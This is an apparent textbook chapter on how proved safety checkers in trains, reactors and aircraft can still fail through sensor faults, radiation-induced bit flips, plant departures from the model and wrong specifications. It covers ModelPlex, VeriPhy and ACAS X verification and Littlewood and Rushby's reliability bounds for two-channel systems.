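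A common cause can also defeat the test that should reveal a fault. The Lion Air sensor was probably miscalibrated during its repair. The repair shop's instrument had a switch that could introduce a bias if it was in the wrong position. If the switch stayed there for the final test, which used the same instrument, the sensor would appear correct.

Another weakness is that one faulty sensor can send different values to different computers. Suppose three sensors measure the pressure for a trip with a limit of 2,450. Two healthy sensors read 2,448 and 2,452, which is a normal difference. The third is faulty and sends 2,400 to computer A and 2,500 to computer B:

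| Computer | Readings received | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400, 2,448, 2,452 | 2,448 | No trip |
| B | 2,448, 2,452, 2,500 | 2,452 | Trip |

Both computers run the same correct program and take the median correctly, but they reach opposite verdicts. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. The computers could exchange the readings they received before voting, but a faulty computer could also pass on different values to different partners. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that if messages are unsigned and one participant may do this, agreement requires at least four participants.

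A difference in timing can have a similar effect even when the sensor sends the same signal to every receiver. On the A330, each flight computer had two channels that calculated the same commands and compared their results. Separate teams had written the channels' software from the same specification. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, which usually made the comparison more robust. On Qantas flight 72, they got different angles of attack from the same spikes. The first computer registered a fault in its control of the elevators, and the aircraft switched to others that used the same algorithm. The ATSB found no relevant physical fault in any of these computers. Comparing the two channels' results could not correct the mistake in their shared specification.

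### Different sensors, plausibility checks and safe defaults

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A train can measure its speed by counting wheel turns and also with a radar pointed at the track. A sliding wheel affects the wheel count but not the radar. The two speed measurements will still differ slightly in normal use, so engineers have to choose how much disagreement to allow. If they allow too little, they get false alarms, and if they allow too much, a small bias can go unnoticed.

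Different sensors can also depend on one another. Schiaparelli's radar and motion sensor used different physical principles, but its software needed both to calculate the altitude, so an error in either would make the result wrong.

A plausibility check rejects readings that a model of the plant rules out. If a train's speed reading falls from 20 m/s to 10 m/s in a tenth of a second, the train would have to brake at 100 m/s², which is 20 times what its brakes can deliver. This check catches a sudden jump to a low value, but not a slow drift. It would also reject a true reading if a collision slowed the train that quickly, because the model accounts only for braking.

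Designers must also decide what happens after a check fails. A train can brake, and a reactor channel can vote to trip. Either action may prove unnecessary, but it usually leaves the system safe. A proof can cover this behaviour, for example by showing that the checker never returns "allow" when either reading is marked invalid. Such a proof does not help if a faulty sensor marks its readings as valid, as the unit on Qantas flight 72 did.

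Some plants have no safe default. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air to wait for a better reading, and Schiaparelli would have reached the ground regardless of what its software did. Designers of such systems need another source of information or a way to continue with less of it.

### Deliberate deception

Spoofing weakens arguments based on probability. Two independent sensors may be very unlikely to fail at the same time, but an attacker can deliberately interfere with both. Several sensors of the same type may therefore give little more protection than one.

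In 2013, Yasser Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated an attack on the wheel-speed sensors used by anti-lock brakes. These sensors detect changes in a magnetic field as a toothed ring turns with the wheel. The researchers placed a thin electromagnetic device near a sensor and used it to cancel the true signal and add a false one. This let them change the measured speed without altering the brake computer's program.

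A proof of that program would still have been valid during the attack. The experiment shows that a sensor can be vulnerable even when nobody can tamper with the software or the messages it receives. It required equipment close to the wheel, so it doesn't show that someone could easily do this to a passing car. An attacker who changed the reading slowly could stay within the limits of a plausibility check, so the best defence may be another sensor that the same equipment cannot affect.

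### How often sensors are to blame

A frequently quoted breakdown of failures in industrial safety systems, attributed to the offshore reliability database OREDA, gives the following shares:

| Part of the system | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Sensors | 42% |
| Logic | 8% |
| Final actuators, such as valves | 50% |

These figures classify failures by the part that failed, whereas HSE's classify incidents by the stage of work at fault, so the two sets don't contradict each other. If every part worked but the trip limit was wrong, HSE would count a specification error, but a database of equipment failures might not include the incident.

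The shares come from particular kinds of equipment and would differ for a train or an aircraft. They also don't show how many of the failures were dangerous. But if a plant had a similar pattern, a perfect proof of the checker's code could prevent only part of the 8% of failures that occur in the logic, because those include broken hardware as well as programming mistakes. Half of the failures would occur after the checker had produced its output, in the valves and other devices that act on it.

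## When the hardware or the physical process departs from the model

A theorem about a checker's code assumes that the processor executes each instruction as its manual describes. The stopping theorem also assumes that the brakes deliver at least the deceleration b. Either assumption can fail even when the code, the specification and the sensor readings are correct.

### How a bit flips

A computer stores each bit in the electrical state of a few transistors. Williams (2026), in *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software*, explains how radiation can change that state. A charged particle passes through a transistor in a few picoseconds but leaves disturbed charge behind, which can switch the transistor on or off and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call a flip caused by a single particle a single-event upset. It usually does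 no lasting damage, and writing the correct value again repairs it. Electrical noise can also flip a bit, for example when a neighbouring wire or memory cell changes state rapidly.

Bit flips are more common at cruising altitude than on the ground. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, quotes an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a checker with one kilobyte of similar memory would have a flip about once every two years, but a fleet of 6,000 aircraft with one such checker each would have one about every three hours.

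### What a flip does to a correct program

Suppose the braking checker stores its braking rate of 5 m/s² as the binary number 00000101. The table shows the distance it then requires at 20 m/s. The correct distance is 42.8 m.

| Bit that flips | New value of b | Distance required | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 64 | 69 | 5.0 m | Missed alarm |
| The 8 | 13 | 17.7 m | Missed alarm |
| The 4 | 1 | 206.0 m | False alarm |
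| The 1 | 4 | 53.0 m | False alarm |

Changing a 0 to a 1 makes b larger, so the checker brakes too late. Six of the eight bits are 0, so six of the eight possible flips are dangerous. The code theorem still holds after any of them, and the checker keeps using the wrong value until something rewrites it. A flip in a speed reading would usually last only one cycle.

Flips can also affect the program's instructions. Williams lists four things a working processor may do when it encounters a corrupted instruction or address: reset, raise an error, halt, or carry out a different valid instruction and continue. The last is the most dangerous. If the flip changes the result of a comparison, the program takes the wrong branch. If it changes the address of a jump, the program may land in the middle of code it was not authorized to run, with whatever values its registers hold.

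Adding more checks before an action doesn't necessarily help. As Williams points out, a particle may hit the last gate in the chain, and the earlier logic can't then prevent the action. If a checker allows or blocks actions through a single output bit, that bit is a weak point however good the policy is.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners typically use memory that corrects its own errors, though this doesn't protect the processor's registers or cache. Their main defence is redundancy, with several channels doing the same calculation. Software can also protect data. The Airbus A380's landing gear software, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, and restored a damaged copy from the others.

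### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

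The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, the pitch-down probably happened as control switched between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause.

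On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In its alert to airlines, which AeroInside also quotes, Airbus said the vulnerability affected one type of ELAC when it ran software version L104. The European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November, except for short flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The American regulator issued a similar order, later published as FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

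The recall potentially affected around 6,000 aircraft. According to Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 still needed the modification by 1 December. The remedy was to go back to the previous software version, L103+. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only this software change, while ch-aviation understood that older aircraft needed new hardware. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the withdrawn update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

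The evidence for a bit flip is indirect. SIDC reports that Airbus tested various explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a radiation-induced upset. Radiation was ordinary that day, however, and two specialists quoted in University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) found it "somewhat puzzling" that Airbus had referred to intense solar radiation when no solar event was under way. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely.

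Investigators have published little about the mechanism since. The NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026 describes a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, describes a computer malfunction in similarly cautious terms. It keeps the ban on L104 but allows newer approved versions as well as L103+. The worst case it describes is an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked protected copies of its data, but he presents this as a guess.

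If the explanation is right, a software change made a previously harmless kind of hardware fault dangerous. An ordinary correctness proof would not have exposed the difference, because it assumes that memory keeps its contents. Such a proof could have succeeded for both L104 and L103+ even though only one of them tolerated a bit flip.

### Putting faults inside the theorem

A proof can account for hardware faults if its model of the computer allows them to happen. The theorem then covers every fault of the kinds modeled, at every moment it could occur.

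NASA's Reliable Computing Platform, a research design from around 1990, did this for whole computers. Ben Di Vito, Ricky Butler and James Caldwell designed a flight-control system in which several identical computers run the same program and vote on the results. The central theorem is that the voted output equals that of a single imaginary computer that never fails, as long as a majority of the real computers are working at each step.

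The theorem places no limit on what a faulty computer may do, so the engineers didn't have to list the effects of every possible bit flip. It also covers recovery from temporary faults, after which a computer counts as working again only once it has replaced its damaged memory with voted values. The team proved the connection in layers with EHDM, a predecessor of PVS, going from the imaginary computer to replicated computers running in step, and then to separate computers with their own clocks. A proof could not establish how often a majority would be working, so the engineers had to calculate that probability from failure rates.

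*Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2019) adds hardware faults to a model of a reactor protection system. The system, partly based on a published design and partly invented, has four divisions in separate buildings. Each division has one unit that compares measurements with limits and another that votes on the results from all four.

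In the faulty division, any signal may take any value at any moment and may be marked as valid or invalid. This covers a broken sensor, a damaged cable or an overheated processor. Earlier models of this kind were often too large to search, so Buzhinsky and Pakonen used the system's symmetry. Since the divisions are identical, it is enough to model one healthy voting unit and put all the faults in one other division. The tool first checks that swapping the inputs makes no difference.

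Without faults, the reactor trips only if measurements in at least two divisions pass their limits. With one faulty division, a measurement past its limit in a single healthy division may be enough, as in the earlier voting table. A further check showed that the faulty division can't cause a trip by itself.

Messages between units can also arrive late. When Buzhinsky and Pakonen allowed delays, exhaustive searches often failed to finish within ten minutes. A faster method that looks only for failures within about 20 steps finished for every property it could handle. The longest failure it found took 14 steps, which suggests but doesn't prove that the limit was high enough.

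*LAPSE* (2026) describes a method for proving in Rocq that machine code still works when the processor skips an instruction. Many corrupted instructions have this effect because they do nothing relevant to the program. Suppose the braking checker has stored the distance left in register a0 and the distance required in a1. The last part of its machine code might be:

```text
        blt  a0, a1, brake   # too little room: go to "brake"
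        li   a0, 1           # answer 1 = allow
        ret                  # return the answer
brake:  li   a0, 0           # answer 0 = brake
        ret
```

If the calling program treats any answer except 0 as permission, the possible skips have these effects:

| Skipped instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `blt` | The checker always allows acceleration |
| `li a0, 1` | None, since a0 still holds a distance above zero |
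| First `ret` | The checker brakes when it should allow acceleration |
| `li a0, 0` | The distance left in a0 counts as permission |
| Last `ret` | The processor runs whatever code comes next |

One remedy for skipped instructions is to write every instruction twice. Running any of these instructions a second time changes nothing, so if the processor skips one copy, the other still runs. This also works for several skips, as long as no two are consecutive. The duplication has to be present in the machine code, so the proof is about that code, not the source program.

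To prove such a claim, LAPSE models each instruction as one that the processor either carries out or skips. A counter limits the number of skips, and a timer sets the minimum gap between them. Allowing skips adds cases to the proof at each instruction, but in duplicated code most of these cases are alike, and the same argument can be repeated automatically.

The first test was a routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, that checks whether two blocks of memory are equal. An expert took about an hour to prove a duplicated version correct when no faults occur, and another 15 minutes to extend the proof to cover one skip. With a slightly different automatic search, the proof also covered two non-consecutive skips. A password checker that calls this routine three times and takes a vote was harder to verify because its code was only partly duplicated. The proof took a less experienced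 user 12 hours. Including faults lengthened it from about 260 lines to 400.

The three theorems cover very different faults:

| Work | Faults the theorem allows | Faults it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Computing Platform | Any behaviour by a minority of the computers | Loss of the majority, and mistakes in the program they share |
| Buzhinsky and Pakonen | Any signals from one division, and limited delays | Common causes that affect several divisions |
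| LAPSE | A stated number of single skipped instructions | Corrupted memory, registers or jump addresses, and several skips in a row |

LAPSE would therefore not cover the flip that changed b from 5 to 13. The Reliable Computing Platform's theorem would cover it if the flip affected only one computer and the others still held the correct value.

### Brakes weaker than the model

Faults in the plant can be just as damaging. Suppose worn pads or a slippery rail reduce the vehicle's braking rate from 5 m/s² to 2.5. The checker still uses 5, so at 20 m/s it allows acceleration with 42.8 m left. In the worst case, the vehicle covers 2.01 m during the next cycle, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs

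20.2² / (2 × 2.5) = 81.6 m

to stop. It needs 83.6 m in total and has 42.8. It passes the stop point at about 14 m/s and comes to rest almost 41 m beyond it.

The program ran correctly and its sensors are accurate, but the stopping theorem doesn't apply to this vehicle. An engineer could enter 2.5 for b from the start, but the checker would then intervene about 41 m earlier on every approach at this speed, even on a dry track with good brakes.

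### ModelPlex

Another option is to monitor whether the vehicle still behaves as modelled. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives a test for this from the same model that the safety proof uses.

The test compares two observations. Let d and v be the distance left and the speed at one moment, and let d⁺ and v⁺ be the values observed a short time later. If the model is accurate, at least one of its possible runs must lead from the earlier values to the later ones. Differential dynamic logic can express this directly:

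```text
⟨cycle⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)
```

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run", whereas the square brackets in the stopping theorem meant "after every possible run". This formula still contains a program and differential equations, so a checker can't evaluate it quickly while the vehicle is moving. ModelPlex uses proof steps to simplify it until only arithmetic remains. For a vehicle that has braked for t seconds, the result is:

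```text
0 ≤ t ≤ e  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0
v⁺ = v − bt
d⁺ = d − vt + bt²/2
```

Because each simplification is a proof step, any pair of observations that passes the test is possible in the model. If every pair passes, the recorded journey is also possible in the model, so the stopping theorem applies to it.

In this exact form, the test would reject almost every real vehicle, including one that brakes at slightly more than 5 m/s². Engineers therefore need to prove safety for a range of behaviour, such as any deceleration of at least b. The condition on speed then becomes v⁺ ≤ v − bt while the vehicle is moving. In later work (2018), Mitsch and Platzer also allowed for sensor error by checking whether any true values close to the readings would fit the model.

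ModelPlex can produce two other tests. One checks a command before the controller carries it out, as the braking checker does. The other predicts whether the system would still be safe after the next cycle if the plant departed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the system might become unsafe, it switches to a safe fallback action in advance.

Mitsch and Platzer tried the method on models from earlier proofs, including a water tank, cruise control, train control and a robot that avoids obstacles. They measured the proof work needed to derive each test and the size of the resulting formula. The method could handle existing models, but the experiments could not measure how often a real train or car would depart from its model.

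### When detection comes too late

In the example with weak brakes, the test fails after one cycle of braking. The speed should have fallen from 20.2 to 19.7 m/s, but it has fallen only to 19.95. By then the vehicle has 38.8 m left and needs 79.6 m to stop. It would have to brake at more than 5.1 m/s² to stop in time, so detecting the fault helps only if there is a second, independent brake.

The checker can't detect weak brakes until the vehicle uses them, and it delays braking until the last safe moment. One solution is to apply the brakes briefly much earlier in the journey. If the deceleration measured in this test is 2.5 m/s² and the stop point is still 200 m away, the checker can use 2.5 for b from then on. The stopping theorem then applies to the vehicle again, provided the brakes get no worse.

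Sensor error slows detection. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.25 m/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s, and the test has to tolerate a discrepancy of that size. Brakes that deliver 2.5 m/s² take three cycles to produce a larger discrepancy. Brakes that deliver 4.9 m/s² never produce one during the stop, because the speed is never more than about 0.4 m/s above the value in the model. In the worst case, a vehicle with these brakes still overruns the stop point by 0.8 m.

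The predictive test can act before a departure occurs, but only if engineers have stated how large the departure might be. If the test is to cover brakes that stay at 2.5 m/s² for the whole stop, the vehicle needs 83.6 m of room from the start. Prediction therefore requires as much extra distance as entering the lower value of b.

### VeriPhy

A ModelPlex test is a formula about real numbers, so it still has to become a program. VeriPhy, which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, carries both the test of the commands and the test of the plant down to machine code. It connects several proofs:

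1. KeYmaera X proves that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex derives the run-time tests from the model.
3. VeriPhy replaces real numbers with pairs of machine integers that give a lower and an upper bound.
4. CakeML, a verified compiler, translates the resulting program into machine code.

The third step deals with the rounding problem in the braking checker. A speed of 20.009 m/s might become the interval from 20.00 to 20.01 m/s. The comparison can then be true, false or unknown, and VeriPhy treats "unknown" as a failure. Rounding can therefore cause a false alarm, but it can't make the program accept a command that the exact test would reject.

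The program sits between an unproved controller and the plant, and replaces any command that fails the test with a proved fallback, such as stopping. The final theorem guarantees safety for as long as the observations of the plant also pass their test. The system's builders still have to trust the hardware and the short pieces of code that read the sensors and send commands to the motors.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the generated program on a small commercial robot that drove in a straight line and had to stop before an obstacle. In 2019, they extended the method to simulated ground vehicles that follow curved routes between waypoints. The vehicles could satisfy the model's assumptions in practice, but they had to trade off close compliance with the model against driving well. Neither experiment involved a machine as heavy or as fast as a train.

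### ACAS X

Engineers can also use a physical model to examine a system before installing it. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the FAA developed for airliners. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when necessary, issues an advisory to climb, to descend, or to avoid climbing or descending. It chooses advisories using large tables, which its designers computed by optimisation, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, so no simple formula explains each choice.

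Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues did not try to prove the tables themselves correct. In work published from 2015 onwards, they used KeYmaera to prove in which situations each advisory would be safe, and then compared those regions with the tables. Their basic physical model made the following assumptions:

- The two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed.
- The other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed.
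- After a stated delay, the pilot who receives the advisory accelerates up or down at no less than a stated rate until the aircraft complies with it.
- The aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A common assumption is that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches its climb rate after another 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 of the 100 feet it needs. It gains the remaining 61 feet in 2.4 seconds. The advisory is safe only if at least 10.6 seconds remain before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. If they are closing at 800 feet per second, the advisory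 has to come when they are still about 9,000 feet apart.

The proved regions generalise this calculation. In the worst permitted response, the aircraft follows a curve while it accelerates and then a straight line. A climb advisory is safe if the other aircraft, with the required space around it, stays below that path.

Jeannin and colleagues compared the regions with the tables in about 648.6 billion states. The advisory was safe in 97.7% of them and not safe in the other 15.2 billion or so. In one example, the system advised a pilot not to climb, and following this advice would have led to a collision unless a later advisory corrected it.

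These percentages are not collision probabilities. The states came from a regular grid, and many of them may almost never occur in flight. ACAS X also updates its advice every second, so it may correct an unsafe advisory in time. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second kind of region, where an advisory may be unsafe alone but still leaves time for a later one to prevent the collision. They worked with the ACAS X developers, who could investigate the conflicts while the system was still changing.

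The early regions did not cover aircraft that turned or changed their acceleration unpredictably. In 2017, Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues used Coq, as Rocq was then called, to prove a more general condition that allowed both. They used this condition to evaluate a later version of ACAS X.

Any such proof still depends on how the pilots respond. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, an older collision-avoidance system told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew descended. A cargo Boeing 757 was also descending, as its own system had advised, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

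## How much risk a proved checker removes

Before regulators license a plant, they want an estimate of how often its safeguards will fail. A proof doesn't supply one because, although the theorem covers every input, any of its assumptions may be false. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how a proof can contribute to such an estimate.

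The reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. When the station was assessed in the early 1990s, nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. It is simple enough that engineers might claim its design has no faults.

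### Why two failure probabilities don't multiply

Two protection systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will both fail on one in a million only if their failures are independent. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 versions of a program, which programmers at two universities wrote independently from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable over a million tests, but two or more versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

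The usual explanation is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the one in a million we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

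In general, the probability that both fail is

pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pfd is a system's overall probability of failure on demand, and θ is its probability of failing on a particular demand. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two systems' values of θ rise and fall together across demands. Assessors usually don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

A second system still helps, and in the example it makes failures ten times rarer. But an assessor can't work out from the two failure probabilities alone whether the improvement is tenfold or a thousandfold.

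### Multiplying by the probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether the simpler system, channel B, is perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail. Let pA be the probability that the complex system, channel A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect.

The system as a whole can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would shut the reactor down. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so they assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. This gives

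P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The multiplication is valid here because whether B is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B has a fault somewhere is therefore no guide to whether the present demand is hard, and once pA is known, it doesn't change the chance that A fails on this demand. By contrast, if B fails on a particular demand, that demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail on it too.

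A finished program either contains a fault or does not, so it may be unclear what the probability pB means. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that similar engineers using similar methods might have written for the same job. pB is then the chance that a program drawn from this collection contains a fault.

### Doubts about both channels

Assessors don't know pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the company is equally likely to have done good work on both channels, with pA = 10⁻⁴ and pB = 10⁻³, or poor work on both, with pA = 10⁻² and pB = 10⁻¹. Multiplying the average pA by the average pB gives about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The correct figure is the average of the two products, 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost twice as much.

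Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from something the channels share, such as a misread requirement. They collect all these doubts into one number, C, and assume that a shared fault would make the system certain to fail. If PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the case without a shared fault, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

They consider C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system. The bound is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands, compared with one in 1,000 for channel A alone. If both PA and PB were 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be just over 10⁻⁵ because of C.

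### Why a valid proof doesn't make a checker perfect

A program with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, so "B has a valid proof" can't replace "B is perfect" in the derivation. The proof is evidence that helps an assessor choose a small value for PB.

An earlier version of the analysis, Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, goes through what can go wrong with a proof. It divides a total PB of 10⁻³ among the possible mistakes:

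| Mistake | Where it counts |
|---|---|
| Engineers misunderstood the basic requirements | C |
| The formal statements contradict one another | Nowhere, if engineers use methods that rule this out |
| The formal statements are consistent but wrong | A large part of PB |
| The proof leaves gaps, for example between the design and the running code | A large part of PB |
| The proof software accepted a false theorem | About 10⁻⁴ of PB |

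These figures are judgments, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. They therefore used the more cautious PB of 10⁻² in 2012. This raised their bound only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, so even a tenfold error in PB matters little at these values.

The choice of C matters much more, and the argument for a small C is weaker. The 2009 version accepts that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in many safety-critical systems. It answers that a simple channel takes its requirements directly from the safety case, the overall argument that the plant is safe, so a mistake there would put the safety of the whole plant in doubt. This explains why such a mistake would be serious, but it doesn't show that one is unlikely.

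### A controller with a checker

Sizewell B's two systems both wait for a demand. A controller runs all the time, and its checker has to step in when the controller does something unsafe. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound:

missed-alarm rate ≤ M1 + FA × PB

FA is the rate at which the controller violates a safety requirement, and PB is the probability that the checker is imperfect at catching violations. M1 is the rate of missed alarms caused by mechanisms the controller and checker share, such as a speed sensor.

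For example, let FA be 10⁻⁴ per hour, PB be 10⁻³ and M1 be 10⁻⁶ per hour. The bound is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Without the checker, the rate would be about 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the checker makes unsafe events roughly 90 times rarer. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Bound per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PB a thousand times smaller | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FA ten times larger | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
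| M1 ten times smaller | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Making PB a thousand times smaller lowers the bound by only about 9%, so after a reasonably careful proof, these engineers would gain much more from giving the checker a separate sensor than from using a second proof assistant.

If 1,000 trains run the same checker program, either all of them have the fault or none do. PB = 10⁻³ therefore means a one-in-a-thousand chance that every train has a bad checker, not that one train probably does. The bound is an average over these two possibilities, and if the fault is there, the whole fleet could miss alarms at a rate of up to 10⁻⁴ per hour per train.

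The bound also assumes that the checker tests for the right condition. A perfect checker always detects the condition its designers chose, such as a reading above a limit. How well that condition matches real danger can vary between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby say engineers should measure it as a reliability. A complete estimate must also include failures caused by a mismatch between the condition and real danger.

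### False alarms

The corresponding bound for false alarms is

false-alarm rate ≤ M2 + FB × PB2

M2 is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms. PB2 is the probability that the checker is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and FB is how often it would then raise them. A checker that always brakes, for example, is perfect with respect to missed alarms but not false ones.

A missed alarm requires faults in both the controller and the checker, but the checker can cause a false alarm by itself. FA, which makes missed alarms rare, therefore doesn't appear in the formula for false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false alarms have serious consequences. But if tests support an FB of about 10⁻³, a PB2 of about 10⁻³ may be enough.

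To compare the two kinds of failure, assessors multiply each rate by the harm it causes. Continuing the illustration, let M2 be 10⁻⁶ per hour, FB be 10⁻³ per hour and PB2 be 10⁻³, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The checker then reduces the total risk as long as a false alarm does less than about 50 times the harm of a missed one. If the fault is certain to be present, the checker raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours and increases the total risk if a false alarm does more than about a tenth of the harm of a missed one.

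The harm can be severe. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines flight 903 stalled several times. A checker on board treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the checker triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

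As at Warsaw, the checker had followed its specification. In 2009, Littlewood and Rushby thought the designers should have used a stricter condition and a milder response. By 2012 they had concluded that a checker was probably the wrong solution. They suggested changes to the wider design instead, such as a fault-tolerant data connection, or check values sent with the data to reveal corruption.

False alarms matter most for plants with no safe default, such as aircraft in flight. But even a car, which can usually stop safely, may be hit from behind if its checker brakes suddenly for no reason. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, studied this problem in automated driving. Their checker has a simpler view of the road than the controller, so it may draw a larger danger zone around an obstacle and reject a safe path.

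In their design, the checker sends its map of free space to the controller, which then plans a path only through space that both classify as free. They proved in an abstract model that this removes such false alarms, assuming that at most one of the system's three parts fails. The ride is less comfortable, however, because the car has to avoid everything the checker wrongly classifies as blocked.

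### What the checker should check

One way to specify a checker is to copy the controller's own requirements. Littlewood and Rushby argue against this, citing an incident in February 2005 when two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The crew landed at Amsterdam.

Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one the system rated healthier was in charge. That computer was issuing correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could have warned the crew. According to AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus A340-642, G-VATL, 9 February 2005* (2007), the official British investigation, the aircraft's warning computer ignored this device because it registered at least one fuel computer as still working. Littlewood and Rushby guess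 that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer could measure the fuel levels more accurately.

A checker that compared the fuel computer's commands with its requirements would have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest testing a property from the aircraft's safety case instead, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. This could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight, whatever the cause of the problem. They chose this example with hindsight, but the general advice is sound because a checker that repeats the controller's requirements also repeats any mistakes in them. The braking checker fits this advice because it tests whether the vehicle can still stop, regardless of how the controller chose its speed.

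### How regulators credit proofs

In aviation, the required evidence depends on how serious a failure would be. For a catastrophic failure, the target rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby (2010), in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, explains this target using a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁸ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems that could cause a catastrophe and the fleet should never have one, each system can have a catastrophic failure rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 10⁹ hours of operation, or 114,000 years.

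Regulators therefore rely on standards that list what developers must do. Rushby counts 65 objectives for software at Level B of the DO-178B standard, which corresponds to a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 66 at Level A, which corresponds to 10⁻⁹. One more objective seems unlikely to make software a hundred times more reliable. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this work is best understood as evidence that the software may be perfect.

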